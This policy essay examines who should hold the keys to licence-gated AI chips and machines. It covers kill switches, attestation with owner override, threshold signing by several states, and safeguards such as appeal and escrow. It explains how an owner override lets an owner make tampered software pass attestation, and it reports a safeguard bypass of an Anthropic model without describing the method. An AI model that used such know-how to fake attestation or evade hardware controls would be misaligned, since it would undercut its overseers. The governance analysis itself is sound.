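NIST's work on agent identity has so far concentrated on easier cases. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask how an agent should prove its authority and whether its permissions should change when it gains tools. Their project covers agents inside companies and, for now, leaves out "external agents from untrusted sources". That is a reasonable place to start, because a company can control both its agents and the systems they use.

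The draft drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NIST followed it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post on design principles by Booth and three colleagues (2026). A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains one of the main login standards, told NIST in March that today's identity systems are "still maturing" and so provide coarser control than people expect.

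Chipmakers may eventually help govern agents. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia now offers a platform with software controls for agents and optional hardware monitoring. A company can use it to supervise its own agents, but an owner who doesn't want supervision can leave the monitoring off.

Banks and other services will therefore have to deal with some agents that pretend to be people. They could check all customers more strictly, for example by requiring an attestation report from an approved phone. This would stop some agents but also shut out some honest customers, such as GrapheneOS users.

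## Who should hold the keys, and who can overrule them?

A manufacturer that refuses a licence is stopping a machine that somebody else has bought, so it needs a stronger justification than a bank does when it protects money it holds by refusing an agent's payment. The argument for giving manufacturers this power usually has four steps.

1. Some AI systems could do serious harm once they are in use.
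2. Nobody can trust every owner to prevent it.
3. The manufacturer can stop a machine faster than anyone else.
4. Therefore the manufacturer should hold the key.

Some AI systems could do serious harm, but so could stopping the wrong machine. According to NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its GPUs are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar systems. The risk of harm from AI therefore supports a gate only on machines or uses where that risk outweighs the risk of a mistaken stop.

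Some owners are careless or hostile, but a manufacturer can misuse its position too. For years Deere kept repair software from farmers while its dealers charged for the work.

The manufacturer's speed matters less than it seems. The delivery robot has a seven-day licence, so it can run for up to seven days after the manufacturer refuses to renew it. If an outside panel took two days to approve each refusal, the maximum would be nine days. Emergencies that can't wait that long usually need a stop button anyway, because seven days would also be too slow.

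Even if the first three steps were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A locksmith can change a lock faster than a judge can, but a court decides who gets evicted. A manufacturer could also run the server that signs licences while someone else decides which machines to refuse.

### The quarrel over trusted computing

Much of this argument took place two decades ago over personal computers, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were promoting "trusted computing", a design in which a security chip records what software a PC has loaded and can prove it to others. The security researcher Ross Anderson, one of its best-known critics, asked whose security it would improve in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). He thought software and entertainment companies would be able to trust such a PC more, but its owner would be able to trust it less.

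His main objection was that whoever controlled the system would have power over everyone's computers, as if everyone had to use the same bank or lawyer. A software company could use that power to keep its customers. In one of his examples, a law firm with protected documents from a thousand clients needs each client's permission to move them to a rival word processor. He also warned that courts or government agencies could take over the remote control without users' knowledge.

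Owners would be able to switch the system off, but the chip would then withhold the keys to their files and bank accounts. Anderson expected that losing this access would be intolerable by 2008. He was too pessimistic about PCs, most of which now have a security chip but still let their owners install almost any software. He was more accurate about phones, since some GrapheneOS users can't open their banking apps.

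Anderson also reported a more charitable view from Roger Needham, who ran Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham pointed out that we sometimes want to constrain a machine's user, for example to stop people altering the odometer before they sell a car. The odometer is a better comparison for AI than copied music, because the lock protects someone other than the manufacturer.

### Why owner override protects owners and defeats a gate

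Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted most of trusted computing but objected to its form of attestation. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he gave the example of banks that insisted on Microsoft's web browser. Customers could make another browser identify itself as Microsoft's without the bank knowing. Attestation would reveal which browser they were really using, so a company could force people to use the software it preferred.

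He proposed a feature called owner override. An owner who was physically at the computer could make it sign a report describing any software the owner chose, even software it wasn't running. A hacker or virus could not do this, so a report would still reveal changes the owner didn't know about.

Suppose 1,000 data centres must each prove that they run approved software. Intruders have secretly altered the software in 10 of them, and the owners have altered it in another 10.

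| Data centres | Ordinary attestation | Attestation with owner override |
|---|---|---|
| 980 unaltered | Pass | Pass |
| 10 altered by intruders | Fail | Fail |
| 10 altered by their owners | Fail | Pass, if the owners wish |

With owner override, a passing report means either that the machine runs the approved software or that its owner wants people to think so. This is good enough for a hospital that checks its own server, because the hospital has no reason to deceive itself. But it is useless to a regulator, who needs to know whether the owner is cheating. Better engineering can't fix this, because the same feature protects the owner from both a bank's demands and a regulator's. Similarly, if owners could override a licence check, it would constrain only those willing to obey anyway.

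Schoen acknowledged that owner override would make it impossible to stop cheating in online games, or to control what happens to data sent to an adversary's computer. He thought this was acceptable on a PC, where the owner's choice of browser harms nobody. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cluster that could train a dangerous model.

Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies resisted the idea. Some developers argued that owners didn't need it because they could always decline to give a report. Schoen replied that people would face enormous pressure to give one if important services required it.

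A contributor to a debate at Stanford CIS (2003), a law school centre, discussed the alternative of keeping the reports accurate but regulating their misuse. The contributor wasn't sure which was better, and guessed that lawyers would prefer regulation and technologists the override. For AI chips, only regulation leaves the gate working. A law could let a regulator demand attestation for a stated purpose and forbid manufacturers to use the same reports against competitors. But the contributor noted that a company can easily present an anti-competitive motive as a security concern.

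Phones that run GrapheneOS offer a compromise, because the owner can choose the operating system but can't change how the attestation report identifies it. This works when the owner needs a service from someone else, such as a bank. It would do little about a secret AI cluster, which can train a model without anyone else's cooperation.

### Other people can use the manufacturer's key

In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008), law professor Jonathan Zittrain considered devices that only the maker can change after selling them. He argued that a maker with this power could be compelled to use it.

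Zittrain's main example was a patent case between two makers of digital video recorders. In August 2006 a Texas court gave the loser, EchoStar, 30 days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing machines in customers' homes. Courts don't normally send anyone from house to house to collect infringing products, but EchoStar could disable recording on all the machines with one update. The order was on hold during the appeal when Zittrain wrote, and the companies settled in 2011.

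Zittrain also worried that easier enforcement would make mistaken orders more effective, and that a government without independent courts would get the same tools. A critic at the Technology Liberation Front accused him of presenting a false choice, since open and tethered devices can exist side by side. They have so far, but that would be less reassuring for AI chips, because a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones and a law could require licences on all of them.

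In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic restrict access to its models within hours. The Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order didn't cover.

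The two sides gave different accounts of the reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown that the method was dangerous and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

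The government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It took 18 days to undo an order that had been carried out within hours. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation about the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. No evidence has settled the question, but issuing an order without publishing the reasons encourages such speculation.

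Since then the government has drawn up a framework for reviewing advanced models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

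Anthropic's models run in data centres, so the government could cut off customers without touching their hardware. If chips needed licences to run, a similar letter to the manufacturer could stop machines that customers had bought and installed abroad. An industry source quoted in Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said American AI systems are harder to sell because foreign buyers think Washington could disable them.

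### China's accusation and Nvidia's answer

China had already raised this fear about chips. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip that the United States had just allowed the company to sell there again. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report in which the regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. The quoted passage doesn't name the experts or describe how the chips would do this.

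Nvidia denied it, and in its reply also argued against American proposals for such controls. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote that a kill switch would be a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. He compared having one to buying a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government design that encrypted communications but gave the authorities a way in. The chip failed partly because few people wanted to buy it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze also showed that users could keep the encryption and shut the authorities out. The example supports Reber's point about trust and also shows that a control aimed at the user may not work.

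Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch that responds to a command. It applies less well to an expiring licence that the buyer knows about, since a hacker who breaks into the chip finds no hidden command to send. But his warning about single points of failure still applies, because the licence-signing key and the licence server would each be one.

NVIDIA also contrasted kill switches with software that customers use with their "knowledge and consent". It has since made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for overseas neoclouds, and *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company will also send inspectors. Those customers know about the tracking, but they can refuse it only by going without the chips. Schoen described much the same pressure in 2003.

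### When one company decides, and when it closes

A private company can also face decisions that people normally expect a government to make. In September 2022, Ukrainian naval drones heading for Russian ships near Crimea lost their connection to Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who heads the company, that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that coverage had not been active near Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to turn it on. In 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate.

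Whether SpaceX withdrew Starlink coverage or declined to extend it matters when people assign blame, but the drones lost their connection either way. An expiring licence blurs the same distinction, because a manufacturer can stop a machine by not renewing it. The public depended on a biographer and journalists to learn what had happened, since SpaceX had no duty to record or publish its reasons. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave a government at least some say.

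Manufacturers can also go out of business. Embodied sold Moxie, a roughly $800 companion robot for children that relied on the company's servers to hold a conversation. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through, and that the robots would stop working. It later released an update that let owners connect their robots to a program running on their own computers.

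The rescue was decent, but it depended on staff who were willing to do the work and still had the signing keys. A company that closed overnight could not have issued the update. Without it, every family would have lost the use of its robot, even though nobody had stolen anything or refused anyone permission.

### Four possible key holders

| Key holder | Abuse | Speed | Continuity | Accountability |
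|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Can favour its own sales and repairs, and a government can compel it | Hours | Ends if the company fails | Contracts and competition law, often years later |
| Government | Can punish critics or put pressure on other countries | Hours by order, longer with a fair hearing | Outlasts companies, but policy changes | Courts and elections at home, little for foreign owners |
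| Several parties jointly | Several must collude to misuse it | Days or more | Survives the loss of a member, but not a deadlock | Each can blame the others |
| Owner | Can ignore any risk to other people | Immediate | As long as the machine lasts | Ordinary law, after the harm |

The owner should hold the keys when a mistake would mostly hurt the owner, as with most repairs and software choices. If a machine could injure strangers, as a delivery robot could, it seems better for a regulator to set the grounds for refusing authorization and for the manufacturer to run the server. The manufacturer then can't invent new grounds to protect its sales, and the regulator doesn't need to process thousands of renewals a day.

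This division wouldn't reassure a foreign buyer of AI chips, because both the regulator and the manufacturer could be in the country the buyer fears. Joint control could help most in this case.

### Licences that several states must sign

If several states controlled flexHEG chips together, threshold signing would keep any one of them from issuing a licence alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest, for example, that chips could require several states' approval before a large new training run. They want the whole design to be open source and auditable, so that each state could check that nobody had built in a secret way to overrule the others.

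Requiring more signatures makes it harder to license something dangerous but easier to coerce other countries by threatening to stop their chips. Suppose five states share control. If a licence needs three signatures, it takes three states to permit something and three to block it. If it needs four, any two can block it, and if it needs all five, any one can. Because licences expire, states that can block a renewal can stop everyone's chips by withholding their signatures.

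The flexHEG design's compulsory updates create a similar risk. If the states had to agree on each update and failed to, chips in every member state would stop at the deadline, including those doing harmless work. The states could avoid this by agreeing in advance that a deadlock leaves the old rules in force, and by requiring their joint approval only for the largest training runs.

Petrie and colleagues also describe an arrangement that might ease the fears of countries that buy AI from abroad. A developer could place a model on another state's flexHEG chips so that the state could use it privately and the developer could never withdraw it. The state could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. A customer with this arrangement could have kept using its model through the 18 days in June. But the developer could not withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, so it would have to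 be very confident in its testing.

### Safeguards and where they have been tried

Nobody has tested safeguards on AI chip licences, which don't exist yet, but other systems of permission have used all the main ones.

| Safeguard | Where it has been used |
|---|---|
| Written grounds for refusal | US export licensing; account suspensions on online platforms in the EU |
| Appeal | Both of these; film censorship in the United States |
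| Public log | Website certificates; the EU's database of platforms' decisions |
| Escrow, or a stand-in operator, if a company fails | Business software; internet domain names |
| End date | Locks on some American mobile phones |

Before the Commerce Department refuses an export licence, it normally has to tell the applicant why in writing and allow 20 days for a reply. The applicant can then appeal, but the official who hears the appeal works for the same department. These rules apply once a company has asked for a licence, so they didn't stop Commerce from suddenly requiring one in June. US law largely shields export decisions from ordinary court review.

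In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that American film censors must quickly either license a film or go to court, and that they had to prove their case. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any system for licensing model weights should have free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for frontier AI. Anthropic has asked for much the same, while accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

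Appealing is of limited use if the machine stays off until the appeal succeeds. A company whose cluster costs $1 million a day to leave idle would lose $30 million during a 30-day appeal, even if it won. Unless there is an urgent danger, the licensing body could keep renewing the licence during the appeal, perhaps with a limit on the largest jobs.

A public log of licences would help outsiders notice favouritism as well as forged licences. It could also reveal how many chips a company has and when it is expanding, which is one reason US law keeps export licence applications confidential. The log could show the number of refusals and the grounds for them immediately, and the companies' names later. An EU database similarly publishes platforms' reasons for removing posts and suspending accounts without naming the users.

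In software escrow, a supplier deposits its source code with an independent agent, who releases it to customers if the supplier fails. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, requires the companies that run newer domain endings to deposit their records with an outside agent, and in 2017 it went further by bringing in a stand-in operator to run .wed.

For a companion robot like Moxie, the agent could hold a signed update that removes the need for the manufacturer's servers. An AI chip's gate can't open when its manufacturer goes bankrupt, because that might leave 10,000 dangerous chips uncontrolled. A stand-in would have to take over the signing key and keep issuing licences. The law would need to provide for this in advance, because whoever winds up a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors and might otherwise sell the key to the highest bidder.

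An end date is the simplest protection against a manufacturer that keeps a restriction after the reason for it has gone. From 2019, US rules let Verizon lock a new phone to its network for 60 days, after which the phone had to unlock automatically. A delivery robot's licence requirement could end when the manufacturer stops supplying safety updates, as long as the robot's speed limits and stop button remained. An AI chip's end date could depend on how its computing power compares with that of newer chips. Somebody would have to review that comparison regularly, because 100,000 old chips together may still train a model that one old chip could not.
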